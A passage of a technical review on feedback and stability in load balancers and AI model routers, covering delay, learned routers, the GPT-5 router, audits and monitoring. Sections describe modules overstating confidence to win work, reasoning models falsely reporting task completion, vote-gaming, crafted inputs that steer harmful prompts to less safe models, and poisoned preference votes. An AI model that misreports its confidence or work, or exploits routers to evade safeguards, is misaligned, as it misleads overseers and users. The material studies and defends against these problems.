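The formula for the gain limit assumes that every measurement is equally old. *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation* (Abe and Phung-Duc, 2026) studies two modules whose delays vary from request to request. The router has current load figures, but each request takes time to reach its module and counts towards the load only when it arrives. The paper shows that, near an even split, this delay has the same effect on stability as out-of-date load figures.

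The router chooses between the two modules by softmax, with a lower weight for the busier one. The sensitivity θ sets how strongly the router responds to load. With θ = 1, each extra unit of load multiplies a module's weight by about 0.37. If x is the difference in load between the modules, the difference between their shares of new requests is −tanh(θx/2). This is the curve from Kiselev's lock-in model with the sign reversed, so the feedback is negative.

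Each delay consists of L stages with exponentially distributed lengths. With one stage, short delays are the most common, though a few are very long. With more stages and the same mean, the delays cluster more closely around the mean, and as L approaches infinity, they all become equal. The next table gives the arrival rate above which an even split becomes unstable, found by solving Abe and Phung-Duc's equations for θ = 1 and a mean delay equal to the mean service time. The rate is in requests per module per service time.

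| Distribution of the delay | Highest stable arrival rate |
|---|---|
| One stage | No limit |
| Two stages | 9.0 |
| Three stages | 5.1 |
| Four stages | 4.1 |
| Constant delay | 2.3 |

The mean delay is the same in every row, but the outcome ranges from unconditional stability to oscillation at quite low traffic. When delays vary widely, part of each correction takes effect almost immediately and the rest arrives gradually, whereas equal delays make the whole correction arrive late and all at once.

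Increasing the mean delay doesn't always lower the highest stable rate. With two stages, that rate falls from 9 to 8 when the mean delay doubles, but it is 14.4 at ten times the original delay. An operator who records only the average age of measurements therefore can't tell how close the loop is to oscillating.

The gain in this model is the arrival rate times θ, because at higher traffic the same difference in load redirects more requests per second. A router that is stable when traffic is low could therefore begin to oscillate at the daily peak, even if its settings don't change.

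These limits apply to small disturbances. Past the limits, the swings grow only until the router alternates between sending nearly all new requests to one module and nearly all to the other. The model also assumes that a module can start every request on arrival, which is a reasonable approximation for a large group of servers with spare capacity but not for a single busy server.

### Lyapunov's direct method

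Solving for the roots works for a linear equation with a fixed delay. Real load balancers have many modules and nonlinear responses, so researchers often use Lyapunov's direct method, which can prove stability without solving the equations. The method uses a quantity, V, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system runs. If V keeps falling towards zero, the system must approach the equilibrium. The usual example is a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, where V is the ball's energy.

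Without a delay, the routing error follows x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t), and V = x² is enough to show when the error shrinks to zero. Each step multiplies V by (1 − k)², which is below 1 when k is between 0 and 2, the first limit in the table.

With a delay of one step, x² no longer works. In the stable example with k = 0.8, it rises from 4 at step 2 to about 58 at step 4. The next error depends on the previous measurement as well as the present error, so V has to include both:

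V = x(t)² − x(t)·x(t−1) + k·x(t−1)².

For gains above 0.25, V is positive unless both errors are zero. Substituting the routing rule shows that each step multiplies V by k, so V shrinks when k is below 1. This agrees with the limit for d = 1. In the example, V goes from 64 at step 2 to 51.2 and then 41.0, while the error is still growing.

### DLB, a load balancer for AI inference

*DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google has used since November 2024 to spread AI requests over its data centres. The modules are cells, which are groups of servers in one location that all run the same language model. A router near the user chooses a cell, and a second router inside the cell chooses a server.

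The routers that choose cells probe each cell as often as every few milliseconds. Each probe returns the cell's error rate, its number of requests in flight (waiting or running), and a fitted curve that predicts response time from the number in flight. The curve is nearly flat at low load and rises linearly once requests start to queue.

From these figures, the router computes the cost of sending one more request to each cell. Operators can choose from three definitions of cost:

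- requests in flight per server
- expected response time, including the network
- the extra delay a request would cause for all users, plus its own network time

The router can also act on the costs in two ways. Discrete routing sends every request to the lowest-cost cell, so requests can herd onto it. Flow routing keeps a probability for each cell and changes it gradually. Suppose two cells each have a probability of 0.5 and their costs are 1.2 and 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the router subtracts 0.12 from the first probability and 0.08 from the second, then adds 0.1 to both so that they sum to one. The new probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52, whereas discrete routing would send everything to the second cell. The step size is the gain, and a small one acts as a built-in rate limit on routing changes.

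Google uses discrete routing for long-running requests, since a network delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. It uses flow routing for short, frequent requests, because many of them can arrive before the router receives measurements of its last decision's effects.

#### The convergence theorem

The theorem covers flow routing only. It treats requests as a continuous fluid that arrives at constant rates and crosses the network with fixed delays. It also assumes that:

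- each cell works faster as its load rises, up to a finite maximum
- the cells together can handle all the traffic
- a route's cost is a fixed amount plus a part that rises without limit as the cell's load grows, and at very high loads a fixed amount of extra work changes that part by a negligible fraction
- the step size is below a threshold that depends on the network delays

Under these assumptions, and with a mild condition on the loads just before the start, Balseiro and colleagues bound the average distance between the cells' loads and their equilibrium over a run of length T. If all routers use the same step size η, the distance is at most

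2Λ/(ηT) + G₁η + G₂/T,

where Λ is the total arrival rate, G₁ depends on the network delays, and G₂ depends on the delays and the starting loads. Their Lyapunov function has one part for how far the routing probabilities are from equilibrium and another for the loads, for much the same reason that V needed two errors in the example above.

A larger step reduces the first term because the router adapts faster, but it increases the second because the router reacts more strongly to old information. With a fixed step, the second term never goes away, so the theorem allows small, permanent oscillations. Making the run four times as long and the step half as large halves both terms. Balseiro and colleagues do not turn the threshold into a practical setting, but their simulations used a step inversely proportional to the average network delay, which is the same rule that the simple delay equation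 gives.

The theorem also assumes that the cost curves are given. In operation, DLB fits its response-time curves to data that depend on its own routing, and the proof does not cover this second feedback loop.

#### Test results

Google moved 68 services to DLB during 2025. Balseiro and colleagues compared a week before each move with a week after it, adjusting for the request rate. Median response time fell by 17%, and the mean and 95th percentile each fell by 13%. The study had no comparison group of services that stayed on the old system, so other changes made at the same time could account for part of the improvement. The old balancer was also designed for a different goal, minimising network delay, and updated its weights only every few tens of seconds, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from fresher measurements.

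The simulations used DLB's production code with 2 to 10 cells. At 80% of capacity, most versions of DLB cut the mean response time by around 20% compared with random routing weighted by cell size. When all cells had the same hardware, no version was much better than random routing.

In the simulation most relevant to oscillation, requests were ten times shorter, so network delay mattered more. The old balancer then beat every version of DLB except flow routing with the third definition of cost. Discrete routing with the same costs did worse than the old balancer, as one would expect if abrupt changes overshoot when feedback is late.

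### Slower learning and true oscillation

Late feedback doesn't always cause oscillation. Guan and colleagues tested this in Symphony-Coord over 1,000 tasks, updating the agent selector after every 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 tasks. Final accuracy with updates every 10 tasks was close to that with immediate updates. It declined gradually at longer intervals, which they attribute to less frequent learning.

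Delay matters less when the router measures accuracy than when it measures queue length. An accuracy score that arrives 50 tasks late is still roughly right, because sending an agent more work does not normally make its answers less accurate. But more work does lengthen the agent's queue, so the router's own choices may have made a queue length from 50 tasks ago badly wrong. Symphony-Coord's regression also gives each new reward less influence as evidence builds up, which lowers the feedback gain over time.

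Slower learning is still a disadvantage when an agent fails. In another test, Guan and colleagues replayed tasks using the measured speeds and failure rates of five agents, then made a strong agent unreliable. With continued updates, the router recovered after 69 steps, and its share of successful calls fell from 89% before the failure to 84% after it. For a frozen copy of the router, the share fell from 90% to 17%. Updating only every 50 tasks would presumably have lengthened the recovery.

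Symphony-Coord also takes load into account, so it could in principle herd. But Guan and colleagues found that load changed so little during training that the selector learned almost nothing about the effect of load. Their delay test is therefore good evidence about late rewards but little evidence about late load reports.

Operators can tell slow learning from oscillation by lowering the gain, which makes a slow-learning router slower but reduces the swings in an oscillating one. The length of the swings is another clue, since near the stability limit a full cycle lasts about two steps more than four times the delay.

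### Lodestar and the cluster it loads

Some routers learn to predict a quantity that their own decisions change. *Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distributes requests among copies of one language model on different graphics processors. A small neural network predicts how long each copy will take to produce the first token of the answer, and Lodestar sends the request to the copy with the shortest predicted time. The network's inputs include the length of the prompt, the copy's queue and memory use, and how much of the prompt the copy has already processed for earlier requests. A copy that has recently processed the same opening text can reuse that work and answer sooner.

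Lim and colleagues call the resulting loop a circular dependency. They first trained a predictor on records from two simpler routing rules, and it was fairly accurate on held-out records from the same rules. When they let it route requests, it predicted times that were far too short and could no longer rank the copies. Part of the underestimation is probably a selection effect, since a router that always picks the copy with the shortest predicted time will tend to pick copies whose times it has underestimated. The new routing had also put the cluster into states absent from the training records.

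Lodestar therefore retrains after every 1,000 new requests, or every 50 seconds at 20 requests per second. It learns from the time to the first token partly because that measurement arrives much sooner than the total response time, which shortens the delay in the loop. The network does not receive the identity of each copy. Otherwise, Lim and colleagues argue, it could learn that copy 3 is fast, overload it, learn that it is slow, and then leave it idle, alternating from one round of training to the next. This would be a form of herding caused by a learned model instead of a load report. They did not test this design choice separately, so its importance is unmeasured.

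The loop can also be useful. In one test, the share of prompt text that requests had in common rose from 5% to 50% halfway through. Lodestar learned to send requests with the same opening to copies that had already processed it. Each copy then specialised in fewer openings, which made reuse more frequent and strengthened the pattern. This resembles reinforcement during training, except that it changes the module's stored work instead of its weights. A version of Lodestar that stopped learning just before the shift spread the openings over many copies and was slower.

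This positive feedback can fill a copy's memory and force it to discard work that later requests need. Lodestar limits each group of requests with the same opening to two candidate copies when the cluster's memory is more than 80% full. In one test, removing this limit raised the mean time to first token from 1.9 to 3.2 seconds.

Overall, the first token took 1.41 times as long to arrive under a leading hand-written rule as under Lodestar. The ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.15 with identical processors and from 1.25 to 4.38 with mixed ones. These figures include about five minutes in which Lodestar was learning from scratch. Lodestar keeps its 5,000 most recent requests to learn from, along with up to 5,000 older ones chosen for variety. When it learned from recent requests alone, the mean time to first token after a change in traffic was 2.39 times as long, because a settled router mostly collects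 examples of its usual choices.

When DLB classified a cell as slow and stopped using it, the router could not detect when the cell had recovered, which is the usual problem with bandit feedback. DLB now sends background probes, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for all cells, and adds a little random noise to the estimates. Its developers describe these measures as effective but unproven in theory. New services on DLB start by routing on the number of requests in flight, which needs no learned curve and so avoids this extra feedback loop.

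## Users, modules and attackers who can change the signal

Delay and noise mislead a router, and so can people and modules that change what a monitor records, either unintentionally or because they gain from it. The router that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025 shows how much ordinary users can change a signal without bad intent.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it might need, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company kept training the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. The post gives no weights for these signals. It describes the router as temporary,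 because OpenAI planned to merge the models into one.

GPT-5's router failed for part of its first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher broke" and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary, the point at which the router switches to the reasoning model. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company later said it had fixed the routing. OpenAI also let users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). This menu changed the signal too, because people will probably switch more often when switching is easier, even if the routing is no worse.

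Altman reported soon after the launch that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The figures are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

OpenAI's three signals can conflict. Suppose that, on one kind of request, the fast model is right 80% of the time and 5% of users switch away from it. The reasoning model is right 90% of the time, but 15% of users switch away because it is slow. If the reward is the share of correct answers minus w times the share of users who switch, the reasoning model gets the higher reward when w is below 1, and the fast model does when w is above 1. Choosing w means judging how much a user's impatience matters compared with a wrong answer, which more data can't settle.

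What users prefer can also conflict with what is correct. OpenAI acknowledges that making a model less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) sometimes lowers user satisfaction. In those cases, a router that learned only from satisfaction would favour the more flattering model.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped using its router to switch models automatically for users of the Free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the aim as "to maximize choice". These users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select reasoning from a menu. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also told WIRED that, based on user feedback, these users preferred the standard chat experience. An anonymous source gave WIRED a different explanation: the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.

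Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* infers that the change was meant to save money, a reasonable inference given Altman's figures. The router cost less than sending everything to the reasoning model, but probably more than leaving the choice to free users, who had hardly ever picked that model.

Removing the router also ended a safety measure for Free and Go users. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system had begun to route individual sensitive messages to models better suited to them (quoted in Willison, 2025). By October, OpenAI considered an updated GPT-5 Instant as good as the reasoning model at handling signs of acute distress, and routed messages with those signs to it for faster replies. When OpenAI removed the router, it justified the loss of this routing by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety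 benchmarks.

Paying users kept the router longer, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that by the time GPT-5.4 was the newest model, automatic switching was an option under a "Configure" menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a setting that let some business customers redirect the router to a smaller reasoning model that used no credits. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users as well. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety, but the announcement does not explain how it decides or whether it learns from use.

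OpenAI's measurements formed a slower feedback loop around the router, in which staff watched how people used the product, then changed the decision boundary, the menu and eventually the router's availability. They adjusted the reasoning models in the same way. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard reasoning time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and it made another small cut in February after more testing. The January change also shortened a longer setting by mistake, and OpenAI took 25 days to correct it. A router trained on records from before such a change would have outdated estimates of the reasoning model's speed and accuracy.

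No public figures show a runaway loop, in which the router's past choices would push the share of reasoning use further up. Reasoning use jumped soon after launch, when the router began automatically making a choice that most people had never made themselves. If the anonymous account is right, the outer loop was one of negative feedback, in which the router increased the use of slow models, a company metric fell, and the company withdrew the router.

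### What a module gains by exaggerating

ChatGPT's users had little reason to mislead the router, but a module or the company that sells it does if the router assigns work based on modules' stated confidence.

Suppose a module is right with probability p and reports a confidence of r. Its expected squared error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The last term is zero only when r equals p. A module scored on every request therefore gets its best score by reporting its true success rate. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

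A selection threshold undoes the incentive to report confidence honestly. Suppose a module is right 60% of the time, and the router picks only modules that report confidence above 0.8. A selected module earns 1 minus its squared error, and a module that isn't selected earns nothing, so this module earns more by overstating its confidence.

| Report | Does the router pick it? | Expected squared error | Expected reward |
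|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.81 | Yes | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |

An honest report earns 0, and a report of 0.9 earns 0.67. The score still discourages large exaggerations, so the report that earns the most is just above the threshold. An operator might notice the problem if reports cluster there.

In this simple case, a different reward restores the incentive to report honestly. If the reward for being selected were 0.16 minus the squared error, the module's expected reward from exaggerating would be about −0.12 at best, so it would do better to stay out. A module that is right 90% of the time would have an expected reward of 0.07 from an honest report. The 0.16 is the expected squared error of an honest module exactly at the threshold.

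The calculation is harder when modules compete for a limited number of places, because the bar then depends on what the others report. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that proper scoring without compensation of this kind cannot generally prevent manipulation in this setting, and proposes a payment scheme that includes audits. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes an auction in which providers compete for requests and truthful reporting is each provider's best strategy, given the paper's assumptions about errors in the estimates.

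### Predictions that change their own outcomes

In the threshold example, a false report changes where the work goes but not whether an answer is right. Some reports, called performative predictions, also change the outcome, for example by persuading users to accept an answer. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse such predictions in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a prediction as honest if it is performatively stable, or a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the prediction is released.

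For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are provably situations in which some other prediction scores better than the fixed point, even when there is only one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

With squared error, the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose that raising the report by one percentage point raises the true success rate by α points, where α is below 0.5. Setting the slope of the expected error to zero gives

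report − true rate = α × (report − 0.5).

When α = 0.2, events that a forecaster reports at 90% actually happen 82% of the time. The forecaster always exaggerates away from 50%, because confident predictions that come true score best. The exaggeration can reach α/2, which is ten percentage points here, and simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues confirm that limit.

Honest forecasts may also not be enough. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score doesn't favor the 10% forecast, even though it makes a run much less likely. Training reinforcement could put a router in a similar position if a module improves when the router predicts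 it will be good and stagnates when the router predicts it will be bad, since either prediction would then be accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the distortion arbitrarily small for yes-or-no predictions. The rules are impractical because they must penalize a mistake near one probability exponentially more than the same mistake near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small.

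Changing the training procedure is more promising. Repeated retraining, if it converges, leads to a fixed point because each round treats the outcomes as given. Fitting a module's confidence to logged outcomes works the same way and gives the module no reward for influencing them. Reinforcement learning on a module's deployment score can reward that influence. The theory assumes a forecaster that knows its own influence and maximises its score, and Oesterheld and colleagues tested it with simple equations. This work identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how strongly real language models respond to it.

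Research on forecasts that guide a decision is the closest match to routing. One proposal from that research is to have the decision-maker choose partly at random, which can restore the forecaster's incentive to report honestly. Routers that explore at random already choose this way. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead uses audits and a class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

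### Do language models respond to these incentives?

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) simulated ten modules with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Three of them overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45. Choosing the module with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random and far below the 0.95 from using true quality. This result follows from the set-up, because the three inflated claims were the highest in the pool and those modules therefore received every task. The simulation illustrates the possible damage but provides no evidence that real modules inflate their claims.

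The evidence from actual language models is mixed. In *EAIR* (2026), three agents bid to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year, and the routing depended entirely on their bids. The agent with an incentive to exaggerate bid 0.001 below its measured ability on average, while an agent without that incentive overclaimed by 0.148. Self-reports were therefore unreliable in this test, but apparently not because of the incentive. When the agents could revise their bids in competition, the bids became more assertive in 12 of 30 episodes. Misrouting nevertheless fell by 16.7 percentage points, though the 95% interval runs from a 40-point fall to a 3.3-point rise.

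Agents can behave strategically when they understand what they would gain. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents had full information about one another's preferences and were each asked to rank their options. Agents that misreported their preferences got better matches under the Boston mechanism, an allocation rule that can leave honest agents worse off, but misreporting often backfired under a more complicated rule.

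A module can overstate its confidence without planning to. OpenAI notes that reasoning models may become overconfident because training rewards it. When the company removed the images from questions about charts, its older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Routing by stated confidence would further reward overconfidence. An operator who keeps the modules that receive the most work could also end up with an overconfident pool, even if no individual module changes.

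### Harmful requests and less safe models

Cheap models often have weaker safeguards than expensive ones, so a router affects safety even if its designers considered only cost and quality. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 250 harmful prompts, made from 50 questions in five forms each. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and the weak model, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. The researchers then set four open-source routers to send about half of the prompts to each model. When nobody tried to mislead the routers, between 40.4% and 45.2% of the prompts got harmful answers.

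Choosing the model for each harmful prompt by coin toss would have produced harmful answers about 43% of the time. The routers had learned to predict which model would give the better answer, and this gave practically no protection against harmful prompts. For every additional 10% of harmful prompts sent to the weak model, the rate of harmful answers rises by about 6.6 percentage points.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found a more dangerous pattern, in which the routers tested sent most harmful prompts to the weaker model, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B complied every time, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded prompts. Routers that judge difficulty probably rate short, plain requests as easy. Both studies used older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the same problem can arise wherever the cheaper model is less safe.

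Feedback could make this worse, although neither study tested that. Someone who wants a harmful answer will tend to prefer the model that complies and switch away from the one that refuses. A router that learns from preferences and switching could then start sending such requests to the less safe model while measured user satisfaction improved.

A good average can also hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the expensive model is always right and the cheap one is right on 99% of requests, but every failure concerns one type of question about drug interactions. Sending everything to the cheap model would meet a target of 99% of the expensive model's quality, but everyone who asks that type of question would get a wrong answer. Fixed safety rules can protect such a group if the operator has identified it in advance.

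### Monitors that share or accept a module's errors

A monitor built on the same model as a module may have the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose module A is right 90% of the time and module B 94%. The monitor uses the same model as A, so it misses 80% of A's errors but only 20% of B's. It then records success rates of 98% for A and 95.2% for B, and the router favours the worse module. Exploration wouldn't help, because the same monitor would grade any new tests of A.

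This argument has only indirect support. Garg and Sagtani's tests of Gemma 4 found that an automatic judge can be badly biased, and OpenAI reports that GPT-4o, the default grader on one benchmark, often scored responses wrongly. A reasoning model graded more accurately on the samples OpenAI inspected. Both results show that graders make mistakes, but neither shows whether a grader overlooks the errors it would make itself.

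A module can also influence its own grade. OpenAI warns that reasoning models may learn to earn a high reward by lying about having completed a task. In conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, it found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. If a monitor took such false reports at face value, the router would send the module more work. Companies have observed the false reports, but the effect on routing is an inference.

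An agent could exploit a vote in a similar way. Symphony-Coord rewards agents partly for agreeing with the winning answer, so an agent that could guess what the others will choose might earn some of the reward without solving the problem. The gain is limited on labelled tasks, where the reward also depends on correctness.

### Attacks on requests and on feedback

Attackers can craft inputs that mislead a router. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in all four routers they studied, to varying degrees. An attacker might want to run up the operator's costs, degrade other people's answers, or get a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. Raising costs was generally the easiest of these.

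Their defence is a separate detector that examines each request before it reaches the router and blocks any that look manipulated. It detected over 99% of the existing attacks they tested, with false alarms on fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average. This is strong evidence that it works against known attacks, but weaker evidence about new ones. When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is manipulated and the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, the detector would block about 1,000 attacks and 25,000 legitimate requests in every million. The detector also doesn't address harmful requests that the router sends to the weak model without being manipulated.

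Corrupting the feedback could have a longer-lasting effect. Moslem and Kelleher describe routers that learn from public votes on which of two answers is better. If a model won 55% of 10,000 genuine votes, 1,000 false votes against it would reduce its share to 50%.

How long the error lasts depends on how the operator retrains. If each round uses only new data and carries over 6.6% of the previous round's error, the rate Gao and colleagues measured for their two-mode router, almost none remains after two rounds. At the 57% they measured in their lending simulation, almost a fifth would remain after three. But if the false votes lead the router to stop using the model altogether, the low estimate can persist after the false votes end. Old votes that stay in the training data also continue to affect the estimate.

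*DPOison-VL* (2026) found this last kind of persistence in a model that handles images and text. With 8% of the preference data corrupted, most of the effects the researchers tracked were strong by the second pass through the data and remained strong through the fifth. The experiment did not involve a router, so it is still a prediction that corrupted feedback would persist in a routing loop. Meta-Router, a method in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, uses a small set of reliable labels to correct bias in a much larger set of preference votes. It is meant to correct ordinary bias, and deliberately false votes may be harder to correct if attackers concentrate them on requests that the reliable labels do not cover.

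## Limiting and checking a routing loop

An operator often can't tell at first whether a router is reacting to a real change, to noise or to false votes. Safeguards can still limit the damage from a wrong reaction and provide evidence unaffected by the router's own choices.

### Slowing the router down

A rate limit caps how much traffic a router can move in one update, so that a bad signal can't take all the traffic away from a healthy module at once. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lacked such a limit on October 20, 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a load-balancing service started using new servers before their network connections were ready. Healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next, so the service kept removing it and putting it back. This overloaded the system that ran the checks. The resulting delays triggered an automatic failover,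 which took more capacity out of service. Almost three hours after monitoring detected the problem, engineers ended it by turning off automatic failover. AWS then planned a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failover.

A rate limit also bounds the size of oscillations. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two steps, an error of 10 points grew to 21.5 by step 10. If the router can move at most two points per step, the same loop settles into swings of 3.6 points. The swings never die out, because the gain is still too high for the delay. For a similar reason, a rate limit slows lock-in but doesn't prevent it.

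The limit also slows the router's response when a module really fails. If the module has 60% of the traffic and the router can move five percentage points a minute, moving all of the traffic away takes 12 updates. During that time, the failed module receives as many requests as the whole system gets in 3.9 minutes. Without the limit, it would receive only 0.6 minutes' worth.

Limits can differ for increases and decreases. Kubernetes, software for running applications on groups of servers, has an autoscaler that adds and removes copies of an application as its load changes. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-853* describes settings that add at most one copy every five minutes, or that never remove any. A router could similarly withdraw traffic quickly and restore it slowly, although the AWS outage is a reason to limit withdrawals too.

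A tolerance band makes the system ignore small errors so that it doesn't react to noise. Kubernetes (2025) gives an example with 50 copies and a target of 75% processor use. If actual use is 90%, the autoscaler increases the number to 50 × 90/75 = 60 copies. At 80% the same formula gives 54, but the measurement is within 10% of the target, so the number stays at 50. However, an error inside the band can last indefinitely. In a large deployment, 10% can mean tens of copies, so Kubernetes made the band adjustable.

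In a router that compares quality, a band also creates a small, deliberate form of lock-in that favours whichever module came first. If a rival has to be three points better before any traffic moves, one that is two points better never gets the work.

Operators can also make the router update more slowly than the modules respond. If queues take 30 seconds to settle after a change, a router that waits a minute can measure the effect of its last decision before making the next one. This reduces the overshoot that delay causes, but it also slows the response to real changes. Waiting doesn't help with every loop. In Brown and colleagues' example of a module that learns from its traffic, each update multiplied the error by 1.5 when the module was allowed to settle first.

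### Random audit traffic

An audit sends a small random share of requests to randomly chosen modules without consulting the router. The same random choices help a router learn, but an audit uses them to check it. They provide evidence about modules that the router avoids, where evidence is otherwise scarce.

With 100,000 requests a day, a 1% audit covers 1,000 requests, or about 500 for each of two modules. If a module succeeds about 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 percentage points. The margin for the gap between the modules is larger, at 5.0 points, because both measured rates contain errors. If the true gap were five points, the measured gap would exceed that margin only about half the time.

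| Length of audit | Outcomes per module | Margin for one module | Margin for the gap | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

One day's audit can therefore find a module that has clearly broken, but a two-point difference takes about 13 days.

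Suppose a module starts to fail every question about drug interactions, as in Elbakoury and colleagues' example, and these questions make up 1% of requests. Its overall success rate falls by only 0.8 points, which this audit would need more than two months to detect reliably. The audit checks about five drug-interaction questions a day, so a run of failures would stand out almost immediately, but only if the operator tracks that category separately.

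If one module is ten percentage points less accurate, the audit results in about 50 fewer correct answers a day. Grading may be a larger burden, because human graders would need 33 hours to check one day's sample at two minutes per answer, and an automatic judge would add its own errors.

In a shadow audit, the system answers as usual but also runs the other module on the audited requests, so the audit doesn't give users worse answers. Comparing both modules on the same 1,000 requests is also more precise. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of requests, the margin of error for a small gap is about 2.0 points instead of 5.0. The audit requires 1,000 extra model calls a day, however, and collects no user feedback on the answers users don't see. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) proposes testing audit rates from 1% to 30% and reporting how much extra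 computation it takes to recover each percentage point of routing performance. Such figures would help operators decide how much auditing to do.

### Why ordinary monitoring misleads

A router's log may contain far more outcomes than a random audit and still measure a model's performance less accurately. Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, and a cheap model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Its success rate over all requests would be 65%. If the router sends it every easy request but only a tenth of the hard ones, the log shows a success rate of 85%. Suppose an update then halves the model's success rate on hard requests. The logged rate falls by less than two points, to 84%, while a random audit would show a fall of ten points. An operator who relied on the log might send the model more hard requests just after it had become worse at them.

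*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem in medicine. Its example is an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment.

Suppose the algorithm flags 100 patients as high-risk, 40 of whom would return if none had a follow-up. Clinicians book follow-ups for the 80 who seem most ill. The other 20 are healthier, so perhaps five of them return. Among those 20, the algorithm's warnings look right 25% of the time instead of 40%. For patients the algorithm calls low-risk, the same kind of selection makes its predictions look better than they are.

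Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of sudden deterioration. A monitor that ignored the clinicians' choices gave the fastest alarm when risk rose for all patients, but was among the slowest in other cases. Its alarm was fast partly because its measurement had already dropped when the algorithm went into use. The most sensitive of the corrected monitors checked whether the predictions were overconfident within groups of patients, rather than whether they were accurate on average.

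Measures of average accuracy taken from ordinary records can be corrected only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, just as a router's log needs a nonzero probability for each module. This condition is more likely to fail when the algorithm is more accurate, but the overconfidence check does not need it. Random assignment of treatment guarantees the condition, but in the simulations it sped up detection only when outcomes changed for patients with a follow-up. When outcomes changed for patients without one, ordinary records were faster because they contained more of these patients. By analogy, audit traffic should help most with modules the router rarely uses, while the normal log may reveal a fault in the busiest module sooner.

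### A fixed test set and the promises it supports

A test set kept outside the loop helps detect slow changes that are hidden in each version's own data. Every new router runs on the same requests, and none of the results go into training. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a set of new requests and recording the share of test requests whose outcome changes from one version to the next. For a router, the outcome can be the choice of module. Two versions may both send 70% of 1,000 requests to module A, yet disagree about 200 of them. The load figures would be the same, but the share of changed outcomes would be 0.2, and those 200 requests could be inspected. This measure would miss a change in a module's answers if the router's choices stayed the same.

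*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests grouping the test items by risk, running each item several times, and giving each group its own threshold. A failure in the drug-interaction group could then block an update that improved the average score. A fixed test set requires grading, and it needs updating because old requests gradually stop resembling live ones.

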